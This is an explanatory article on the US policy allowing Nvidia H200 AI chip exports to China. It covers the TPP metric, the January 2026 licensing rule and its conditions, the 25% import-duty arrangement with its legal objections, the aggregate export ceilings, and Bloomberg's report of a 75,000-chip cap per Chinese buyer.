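# The 75,000-chip limit on Nvidia H200 sales to each Chinese company

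## The H200 and US controls on AI chips up to autumn 2025

Under the 75,000-chip limit, the American company Nvidia could sell no more than 75,000 of its H200 artificial intelligence (AI) chips to any one Chinese buyer. Hawkins and King reported in *US considers capping Nvidia H200 chips at 75,000 per Chinese customer* (Bloomberg, March 2026) that US officials were discussing the limit. The government later approved the export to China of more than 879,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's statement *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (November 2026). Alibaba got approval for 75,000 chips, but Tencent and its subsidiaries got approval for 150,000, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

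### What the H200 does

The H200 is an AI accelerator, a processor designed for the arithmetic that AI models need. A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and nearly all the work of training or running it consists of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. An accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units that do these calculations in parallel, while an ordinary processor does only a few at a time.

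Even so, one accelerator is far too slow to train a large model. Developers measure training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and the largest models of 2023 took about 10^25 of them. One H200 running at its full rated speed would take about 320 years to do that many. Ten thousand of them, sharing the work without any loss, would take twelve days. Real clusters run well below their rated speed because chips spend time waiting for data, so developers need more chips or more weeks.

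The other reason for linking chips is that the largest models don't fit in one chip's memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes, and an H200 holds 141. The standard unit is therefore a board of eight chips. Lenovo's *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board* describes one with 1.1 terabytes of total memory, on which each chip exchanges data with the others at 900 gigabytes per second. Data-centre operators put these boards into servers and connect the servers into clusters.

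Nvidia lists the H200's power draw as up to 700 watts and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip reads its own memory, as 4.8 terabytes per second. At that rate it can read its whole memory about 34 times a second. Bandwidth matters most when a finished model is answering users, since the chip has to fetch the parameters again for each new piece of text. Nvidia advertises a computing speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips half the multiplications because half the parameters, in a fixed pattern, are zero. Ordinary training seldom meets that condition. Lenovo lists both this figure and the speed without sparsity, which is half as high, about 989 trillion.

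The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation and computes no faster than the H100 before it, but it has more and faster memory. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* puts the gain at 76% in capacity and 43% in bandwidth. Chips of the later Blackwell generation are faster than the H200 and can also work with 4-bit numbers, which the H200 cannot do. The H20, a reduced Hopper chip that Nvidia made for China, is less capable than the H200. AMD's nearest equivalent to the H200 is the MI325X. Hawkins and King describe the two as similar in capability, and under the plan they reported, a Chinese company's purchases of either would have counted towards its 75,000-chip limit.

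### How an export licence works

Nvidia and AMD need permission from the US government to ship such chips to China. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods with both civilian and military uses and sets the licence requirements for each destination. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the law also covers foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of American content. Making a chip in Taiwan therefore does not exempt it.

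*Part 750*, a chapter of the export regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out the licensing procedure. The exporter files an application that describes the goods, the parties and the intended use. Within nine days, BIS approves it, gives notice that it intends to refuse, sends it back, or refers it to other departments, chiefly Defense, State and Energy. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If a department doesn't reply, BIS assumes it has no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides. A department that still objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to a review board under the Commerce Secretary, and finally to the President. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, not counting certain checks on the buyer and delays that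 the applicant accepts.

Every export licence for physical goods sets a maximum quantity and a maximum dollar value, so BIS can limit a buyer's purchases by approving a smaller quantity, without writing a new regulation. But the licence belongs to the exporter. A Chinese company can be the buyer on one licence that Nvidia holds and on another that AMD holds, so a limit on the company's total purchases works only if BIS adds up the quantities on both.

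Licences normally last four years, and BIS can revoke them without notice. They are also largely secret. BIS notes in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the law requires it to withhold licensing information, with narrow exceptions that include requests from congressional committees. Much of what is publicly known about the H200 licences therefore comes from one committee's decision to release them.

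BIS weighs each application under the review policy for the product. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS is likely to refuse the application. The Congressional Research Service notes that some lawyers describe this policy as "effectively barring" the export. Under case-by-case review, BIS judges each application on its merits. The H200 was under a presumption of denial until January 2026.

### How US rules measure a chip

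The main yardstick in the controls is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third (D = A × B + C). Manufacturers count this as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips handle shorter numbers faster but less precisely, and multiplying by the bit length puts speeds at different precisions on one scale.

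For the H200 at 16 bits, the calculation is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the result is the same. Using Nvidia's advertised 16-bit speed would give about 31,700, but that speed assumes sparsity, and BIS counts only the speed without it.

The strictest tier of the controls begins at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, equivalent to 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. The H200 has more than three times that TPP. When the Bureau of Industry and Security created a way to export such chips to China in January 2026, it set a new limit of 21,000, and both the H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below it.

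TPP takes no account of memory or of the links between chips, and much of what follows turns on that omission.

### From the first controls to the H20

The United States had been tightening controls on chip exports to China since 2018, at first mostly by listing particular companies, such as Huawei, for export restrictions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted exports of a whole class of advanced chips to the entire country, on the grounds that the chips, and AI models trained on them, could help China design weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

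The 2022 rule applied to chips that had both high computing speed and fast links to other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers and slowed the links between chips to 400 gigabytes per second, which put them outside the rule. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

BIS closed that route in October 2023. According to the National Law Review (2023), the bureau dropped the test of connection speed and added one for "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. Export Compliance Daily quoted the bureau's explanation that chips below the 2022 limits had still been useful for training. The strictest tier now covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their density reached 5.92. A lower tier, which also required a licence for China,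 began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Without the density test, a buyer could get around the limit on each chip by ordering more small, efficient ones.

The controls also apply to Chinese companies abroad. Alibaba, for instance, cannot buy restricted chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, although Chinese companies may rent such chips from others there.

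Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20, which it announced that November. The Congressional Research Service describes it as an H100 with fewer processing cores and fast memory suited to running finished models. Its TPP was just under 2,400. Hawkins and King credit the H200 with six times the computing capability of anything the Trump administration had previously cleared for China, while TechRepublic's *Trump Weighs Letting Nvidia Sell H200 Chips to China* (2025) puts it at about twice the power of the H20. The first figure is close to the ratio of the two chips' TPPs. The second is plausible for work that depends on memory, which Nvidia had cut much less than processing power.

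The Biden administration introduced limits on the quantity of AI chip exports in January 2025, in its last days. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers and set a cumulative allowance of computing power per company and per country for the middle tier. The allowance did not apply to China, which was in the bottom tier, where export license applications faced a presumption of denial. The Trump administration rescinded the rule later that year, but it is a precedent for limiting chip sales to each buyer.

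### The H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that exports of the H20 to China would need a licence, and five days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) said in a securities filing that the government's stated concern was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of them. TPP does not measure these qualities, and Nvidia had kept them high while it brought the computing speed under the limit.

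The decision stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had "explicitly designed to comply with previous US curbs", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025). Nvidia eventually took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips in the same quarter (Nvidia, 2025).

The ban lasted about four months. In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and of AMD's comparable MI308, on terms that would give the US government 15% of the proceeds. The legal basis for this share was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids BIS to charge fees for considering a licence. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of the money but had published no regulation requiring it. In a filing quoted by Fortune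 (2025), Nvidia warned that any such request could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors with no similar arrangement.

Permission to sell the H20 led to few sales. Capital Brief reported that Nvidia received licences in August to sell certain H20 products to certain customers, but left the chip out of its forecast for the following quarter. Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if "geopolitical" issues went away.

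By then the obstacle was largely the Chinese government. After the approval, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In September China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had violated the terms of a 2020 antitrust review. Those terms are directly relevant to any American limit on volume because they require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors.

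There are at least two possible explanations for why Beijing turned down chips that its own companies wanted. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Beijing may have been using its security complaints as a bargaining tactic to get technical disclosures and better chips than the H20. Hawkins and King stress Beijing's wish to build up domestic suppliers such as Huawei, which lose customers whenever Nvidia's chips are available. Beijing could have had both motives, and the events of 2025 do not show which mattered more. A government that was bargaining would have reason to accept the stronger H200, while one that was protecting Huawei would have more reason to refuse it.

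Nvidia once held over 95% of China's AI chip market. By November 2025 its share had fallen to almost nothing, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he was forecasting no sales there. TechRepublic, citing Reuters, reported on 24 November that the Commerce Department was reviewing the policy that kept the H200 out of China.

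## December 2025 and January 2026: sales allowed, with conditions

### Trump's announcement and the reasons for it

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced on his social network, Truth Social, that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China and that the United States would receive 25%. The government had asked for 15% on the H20. According to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025), the arrangement would also apply to AMD and Intel, and Trump did not specify how many chips he would authorise. He said he had told China's president, Xi Jinping, about the plan and that Xi "responded positively".

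Allowing H200 sales was a compromise between selling China a downgraded version of the newer Blackwell chip and banning all AI chip sales. Trump had earlier suggested he was open to selling the downgraded Blackwell, but key cabinet members opposed it, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. He then told reporters aboard Air Force One that nobody outside the United States would get the most advanced chips, Quartz reported. Officials also disliked a total ban because they feared it would help Huawei. Reuters puts Blackwell chips at about 1.5 times the H200's speed in training and five times its speed in running finished models, so American buyers would keep a clear advantage.

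Beijing's rejection of the H20 also influenced the choice. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* that some White House officials saw this rejection as a win for Nvidia's Chinese competitors and hoped the H200 was powerful enough for China to let it in.

The main security argument for the sales was about Huawei. Trump concluded that the sales carried a lower risk because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Officials had judged Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 equal to Nvidia's NVL72, a system built from Blackwell chips. But CloudMatrix contains 384 Ascend 910C processors and the NVL72 contains 72 Blackwells, so Huawei needs more than five processors to match each Blackwell. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn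 on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* notes "obvious tradeoffs in performance and efficiency". Huawei can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but only if it can manufacture enough.

Estimates of how many chips Huawei can make differ widely. The officials thought it could produce a few million 910Cs in 2026. In June 2025 the US government had put Huawei's output of Ascend chips for that year at 200,000, according to the Bloomberg article excerpted in Climateer Investing's *Trump’s Reprieve for Nvidia’s H200 Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, was much closer to the older figure. It calculated in *Assessing whether NVIDIA H200 production for China would divert chips* (2026) that a million H200s sold under the new policy would provide about four times as much computing power as the chips China could make that year. That implies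 Chinese production equivalent to some 250,000 H200s. If a 910C had half the computing power of an H200, two million of them would be equivalent to a million H200s, four times the institute's figure. The security argument depends heavily on which estimate is right, because H200 sales would add proportionally far less to China's supply if the officials were right.

The officials also expected the sales to keep Chinese developers on American technology. Many AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips, so developers who switch to Huawei have to adapt those programs. The same person said that holding back Blackwell would still leave American customers 18 months ahead in the chips they could buy.

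Diplomacy may have mattered as much. Trump and Xi had agreed a trade truce in South Korea in October, after Chinese restrictions on rare earths temporarily paralysed some American factories. As part of the truce, Trump put a one-year pause on a rule extending US export restrictions to more Chinese companies, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China*. Eric Hirschhorn, a senior Commerce Department official under President Obama, told Reuters it was "a terrible mistake to trade off national security for advantages in trade".

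Applications still had to go through the usual licensing process. Later in December the Commerce Department began an interagency review, which an administration official said was "not some perfunctory box we are checking", according to The Standard's *US launches review of advanced Nvidia AI chip sales to China*.

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security turned the announcement into regulation with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. The rule moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X only just meets the TPP limit.

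The limit on memory bandwidth partly makes up for the fact that TPP doesn't measure memory. But the rule doesn't cap memory capacity or the speed of the links between chips, although BIS had restricted link speed in 2022. Exporters only have to declare these two figures.

Case-by-case review applies only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. Sales to Chinese companies' data centres elsewhere still face a presumption of denial, so the rule is more lenient towards these companies at home than abroad.

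The chip must also be on sale in the United States, and the exporter must report how many it has shipped to customers there. Nvidia therefore could not use this route to sell a new chip made only for China. This fits Trump's complaint about "degraded" products "that nobody wanted" in the Biden years, reproduced in *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25* (TrumpDailyPosts, 2025).

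Meeting every condition does not guarantee a licence. Nearly all the evidence comes from the exporter, in practice Nvidia or AMD, which must certify nine points. The exporter can apply before the certification is ready if it commits to submitting one before export. BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but does not name any. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, described the result as "tough guidelines, weak enforcement" in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*.

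### Independent testing

Before a shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips match the exporter's description. The lab must be headquartered in the United States and test the chips there. It may not have a stake in any party to the sale or benefit from the export beyond its testing fee. No company from China or another country under a US arms embargo may control it.

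The lab measures TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity. It may test a representative sample from each batch instead of every chip. The exporter then sends the lab's certificate to BIS, which can disqualify a lab at any time and for any reason.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can easily check compliance with the testing requirement, but the test results have limited value. They would expose a chip that was faster than declared, but the H200 is a standard product with published specifications, and the greater worry is what a buyer will do with it. BIS described the tests in its press release as verifying "performance and security", yet the rule lists only technical measurements for the lab to confirm. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that it is "widely accepted" that the testing requirement exists so that the government can collect its 25%.

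### No military use

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The sale may not involve parties under certain US sanctions or on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations under special export restrictions. Neither these parties nor any military user may get remote access to the chips. The rule does not mention the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies, and BIS later approved sales to companies on it.

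Nvidia can check a buyer's name against the lists, ask about its plans and investigate its ownership. It is much less able to find out how the chips are being used a year later. US officials could ask to visit the data centre, but they would need China's cooperation, and they would learn little from a visit about which models had been trained on the chips.

Members of Congress raised this problem at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 14 January, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, testified that the ban on military use "would be very, very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce". Representative Jim Costa, a Democrat, said the ban "rings hollow" because of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy, which aims to break down barriers between the commercial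 and military sectors. Under such a policy, the military could later benefit from a model that a commercial buyer had trained for ordinary business, so even an honest assurance from the buyer may not prevent military use.

Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, had concerns about selling the chips but defended the rule, citing its ban on military users and controls on remote access. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, doubted that the administration would choose the right customers. He also pointed to a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China. That case involved unlicensed sales, which the new certifications would not stop.

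### Customer screening by the buyer

Many of the likely buyers are cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Their customers can train models on rented chips, so a rule that covered only buyers would miss many of the people using the chips.

The exporter must therefore obtain a description of the buyer's "Know Your Customer" procedures, the checks the buyer uses to identify its customers and turn away prohibited ones. The exporter sends this description to BIS, along with an account of the site's physical security. It must also list any intended cloud customers that are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Venezuela or Cuba. For a large Chinese cloud company, the list could include most of its customers.

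Other conditions cover models trained on the chips. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer the weights of such a model to users not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Weights are essentially the model's parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model elsewhere. Taken literally, this condition would stop a Chinese cloud company from training a model on H200s and publishing it for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do. The buyer and its customers are also barred from giving prohibited parties remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

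BIS could compare the customer list with its lists of restricted parties, and the buyer could keep records for later inspection. But the Chinese buyer does the screening, and Nvidia reports what the buyer tells it. A prohibited organisation that rented chips through a shell company would have to deceive only the buyer, and a buyer that wanted the business would have little reason to check carefully. Published models are easier to monitor, although BIS would still have to show which chips had trained them.

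### No loss of supply to American customers

The exporter must show that the United States has enough of the product, and that sales to China will not delay any existing or new American order for its advanced chips, including Blackwells as well as H200s. It must also show that making the chips for China will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.

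Congress had just dropped a stronger version of this requirement. The GAIN AI Act, which senators had added to their version of the annual defence bill, would have made chipmakers certify that American buyers had a "right of first refusal", according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). Microsoft and Amazon, both large Nvidia customers, supported the act. Nvidia opposed it, saying the company would not deprive American customers of chips even without the law.

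The White House took Nvidia's side. David Sacks, its AI adviser, asked senators to remove the provision in September, and in November officials urged Congress to reject it, according to Bloomberg's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Negotiators left it out of the bill in early December, days before Trump's announcement. Six weeks later BIS adopted a similar principle by regulation. The bill would have given American buyers a legal right to be served first, whereas the rule relies on the exporter's assurance that nobody will have to wait. BIS can also change the rule without congressional approval.

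BIS could check that assurance by examining order books, delivery times and contracts with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips. Those records would show a late delivery to an American customer, but BIS would find it harder to establish what a factory would have made if China had ordered nothing.

Analysts disagree about whether the two markets compete for the same capacity. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that more H200 production may hold back Blackwell and Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, because TSMC makes all three with the same processes. CSIS's *Export Controls*, however, describes Rubin's supply chain as distinct from the H200's. Only newly made H200s could compete for factory time, since those in stock are already built. Nvidia said it was going ahead with H200 production for Chinese customers, according to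 IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*.

### How the government collects 25%

The US Constitution bans export taxes, so the administration could not charge Nvidia directly for exporting chips. It had to present the charge as an import duty, as heise online's *AI Chips for China* explains.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia would ordinarily have no reason to route chips bound for China through the United States, but the January rule gives it one. Shipments to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out. The chips therefore go to the United States, where the importer pays a 25% duty and the independent lab tests them. Nvidia can send them to China under its export licence only after both steps.

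Trump imposed the duty on 14 January in a proclamation, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* sets out the two narrow technical ranges it covers:

| TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
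| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

Even these chips are exempt from the tariff if they are imported for American data centres, research, startups, repairs, public agencies or most other domestic uses. The tariff therefore applies to little except chips bound for China. Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) calls it "largely a condition" for sales to China.

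Companies that import goods and then export them can often reclaim the duty through a refund known as drawback. The proclamation excludes this refund, which Nvidia might otherwise have claimed as soon as the chips left the country. BIS also requires the testing to take place in the "customs territory" of the United States. Foreign trade zones, where companies can store and process goods before paying duty, count as outside that territory for customs purposes, so this requirement appears to prevent Nvidia from avoiding the duty by having the chips tested there.

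An estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gives an idea of the cost per chip. IAPS calculated that the rule would allow exports equivalent to up to 900,000 H200s. The institute expected the fee to bring in about $6.5 billion. If that sum assumed the full 900,000, the fee is about $7,200 per chip and the price about $28,900:

$6.5 billion ÷ 900,000 ≈ $7,200

$7,200 ÷ 0.25 ≈ $28,900

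At $28,900 per chip, a buyer that took 75,000 chips would spend about $2.2 billion, and the government would receive a quarter of that, about $540 million. If Nvidia absorbed the fee, it would keep about $21,700 per chip. To keep the full $28,900, it would have to charge about $38,500, a third more.

These calculations treat the fee as 25% of the selling price. But a duty is a percentage of the goods' value at import. If that value were lower than the price the Chinese customer pays, the US government would get less than 25% of the sale. The Congressional Research Service describes the figure Trump announced as 25% of "an unspecified sum of money".

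### The legal objections

Trump relied on the authority of Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product if the Commerce Secretary investigates and finds that those imports threaten national security. The Secretary had reported on 22 December that the United States made too few semiconductors and depended on foreign suppliers.

In 1976 the Supreme Court held that Section 232 allows the president to charge fees on imports. In February 2026 the Court ruled that a different law did not authorise tariffs, but observed that Section 232 does authorise duties. The president's power to impose a tariff under Section 232 is therefore fairly secure, and the dispute is over whether he can use it for this purpose.

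The proclamation's stated purpose is to reduce American dependence on foreign chips. But a chip that stops in the United States for a test and then goes to China does not add to that dependence, and the proclamation exempts most of the chips that do add to it. The Congressional Research Service observes that the administration might be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", when the law authorises imposing tariffs to adjust imports.

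A defender of the tariff could answer that it might apply to some chips meant for domestic use and that Nvidia could avoid it by making its chips for China in the United States. Courts have also traditionally given presidents some leeway on tariffs. The argument about domestic production connects the tariff to its stated purpose, but it is hard to reconcile with a tariff that applies to almost nothing except chips passing through the country.

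The duty may also conflict with the Export Control Reform Act, which bans any fee "in connection with" a licence application. The administration can reply that customs officials collect the duty under another statute and that the licensing rule does not mention it. Dong calls this separation "formal, not functional", since an exporter cannot use the licence without first paying the duty. No court appears to have interpreted the ban.

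The constitutional objection is based on the Export Clause, which bars any "Tax or Duty" on goods "exported from any State". The Supreme Court has applied the clause to more than taxes on the goods themselves, striking down a tax on bills of lading, the shipping documents that accompany exports, and taxes on insurance for export voyages. But it has allowed general taxes that exporters pay along with everyone else, such as a tax on a company's whole net income.

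The government's best defence is that it charges the 25% when a chip arrives, whatever happens to it afterwards, and would charge nothing on a chip that Nvidia made in America and exported to China. But the chips enter the country only because BIS requires it before they can go to China, and nearly all chips that stay are exempt. A court that looked at the practical effect would probably treat the charge as a tax on exports. The government could argue that the payment is a fee for a service, such as reviewing the licence, but a fee has to bear some relation to the service, and this one rises with the price of the chips.

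Routing the H200s through the United States lets the government call its fee an import duty, but it also strengthens the argument that the fee is a tax on exports, because the chips then leave for China from American soil. Nvidia's H20s could go straight from Taiwan to China, so it was doubtful whether they were exports "from any State" at all.

Any challenge to the fee would need a plaintiff with legal standing and a reason to sue. Nvidia pays the fee, but if it sued and won, the government could refuse the licences. Two of its shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January, but they sought access to its records, not cancellation of the arrangement. Dong, who works for a legal advocacy group, suggests other plaintiffs, including competing chipmakers, American customers facing delays and states that lose corporate tax revenue. She argues that Trump granted the licences in return for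 the payments, so anyone the licences harm can challenge the fee.

### How many chips the rule allows in total

For each model, the rule limits the total computing power exported to China and Macau to half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The count of American shipments runs from the model's launch to the date of the licence application. BIS describes the condition in terms of shipments in the rule's introduction and in terms of total TPP in the binding text. The results should be the same, because every chip of a given model and specification has the same TPP.

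The national ceiling of about one million chips appears nowhere in the rule. Analysts reached similar numbers by estimating American sales and halving them. CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security, put total H200 sales at two million and assumed that 85% had gone to US customers:

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000 H200s

With AMD's chips included, its estimate rose to the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. IAPS estimated about 890,000 chips, and the Institute for Progress up to one million. Exporters must give BIS their true sales figures, so the government can check this condition more precisely than outsiders can. The government eventually approved about 879,000 chips, which is close to the estimates but does not by itself prove that it used the same calculation. It is also unclear whether officials treated one million as a separate limit or as a rounded version of the 50% condition.

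CNAS estimated that the ceiling could rise to the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if BIS approved other chips that meet the technical limits. But it expected BIS to approve only the chips on which the government collects its 25%, the H200 and the MI325X.

Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X have separate allowances, and AMD's seems to be small. The difference between CNAS's two estimates, converted by total processing performance, is equivalent to fewer than 40,000 MI325Xs. A single licence for 75,000 MI325Xs would require American shipments of at least 150,000, about twice what those estimates imply.

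The wording also leaves some doubt about whether exports under different licences count together. Covington summarises the condition as a limit on chips "exported under the license". If BIS applied the limit to each licence separately, Nvidia could send the full 50% to one customer and the same quantity to the next, with no national ceiling. But BIS refers to "aggregate shipments of the product to China and Macau", which suggests a single running total and better fits a condition meant to keep China's supply below America's.

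Even on that stricter reading, the rule does not divide the total among buyers, so one Chinese company could in principle receive all of it. The 75,000-chip cap would prevent that.

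## January to March 2026: the first applications and the reported 75,000-chip cap

### Why Chinese companies wanted the chips abroad

A few large Chinese technology companies accounted for most of the early demand for H200 licences. Most requests were for chips to use outside China, according to people who spoke to Hawkins and King. Alibaba, for instance, wanted to install H200s in Malaysian data centres.

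Alibaba was already renting advanced Nvidia chips abroad through Megaspeed, a Southeast Asian company, but a chip shortage at home was limiting Chinese cloud businesses. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November 2025 that the company put its own needs ahead of renting out chips when they were scarce, and that its cloud revenue would otherwise be growing faster. Owning H200s in Malaysia would have let Chinese companies sell more computing power to customers outside China.

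The January rule sets a presumption of denial for H200 exports to Chinese companies' sites abroad, which leaves some room for exceptions. But Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, described it to a House subcommittee on 14 January as a flat ban. "You can only import those H200s for facilities in China," he said, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026). He said the aim was to stop Chinese companies from using the H200 to compete abroad with American "hyperscalers", the largest data-centre operators.

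Whether the ban improves security is less clear. A Chinese company can train the same model in Malaysia or China, and American officials would probably find it easier to inspect a data centre in Malaysia.

The ban also depends on BIS enforcing it against foreign subsidiaries. In late May 2026 the bureau issued guidance confirming that exporters need a licence to send such chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere outside the United States. Quartz (2026) quoted a BIS spokesperson as saying that the requirement had been in place since 2023. It was unclear whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to get Nvidia's chips, including Blackwells, without licences, but Tom's Hardware relayed a claim that they had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips in this way. If that is right, some Chinese companies were getting better chips abroad than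 the United States would license them to buy at home.

### Large orders and one small licence

Chinese companies wanted far more H200s than the United States had approved. Nvidia had orders for up to two million for 2026 and only about 700,000 in stock, according to a Reuters report cited in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Needs a Supply Chain ‘Miracle’ From TSMC*. Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, were each preparing to order more than 200,000, according to an earlier Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China expected to approve H200 imports in early 2026, report claims*. Both order figures appear to predate the January rule, so they reflect demand before buyers knew its conditions.

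In February the US government granted Nvidia a licence to sell "small amounts" of the H200 to specific customers in China, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of Nvidia's annual report. It was the only H200 licence Nvidia had disclosed by late that month, and the company had not yet earned anything from it. Nvidia also did not know whether China would let any of the chips in, although Beijing had approved some purchases in January.

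Nvidia had reason to be cautious, because H20 sales under its August 2025 licences had brought in only about $60 million, less than 0.03% of its revenue for the year. It forecast revenue of about $78 billion for the following quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China.

### What Bloomberg reported on 2 March

Bloomberg published its report on the evening of 2 March 2026, according to the time stamp on Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). It reported that the administration "has talked about" limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 H200s. Officials were still discussing the idea, and the January rule contained no such number.

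The new information came from people whom Bloomberg did not name, while much of the background was already public:

| Point in the report | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Officials had discussed a limit of 75,000 H200s per company | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| AMD's MI325X would count towards the same limit | The same people |
| Total sales to China could still reach one million chips | The same people, citing an upper bound that officials had set earlier |
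| Alibaba and ByteDance each wanted more than twice the limit | Their private communications with Nvidia, with no source named |
| Most licence requests were for use outside China | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| Chinese companies could not use the chips abroad | Kratsios's public testimony |
| Nvidia had no data-centre revenue from China | Nvidia's own statement |

BIS and AMD declined to comment and Nvidia did not respond, so no official had confirmed the cap on the record. None of the licences that BIS later approved exceeded 75,000 chips, which supports the figure. The Financial Times later reported a limit of 100,000 per company. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* points out that this conflicts with Bloomberg's figure.

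The statement about Alibaba and ByteDance fits the earlier reports of their plans. If each wanted at least 200,000 chips, a 75,000-chip limit would let it buy at most 37.5% of what it wanted.

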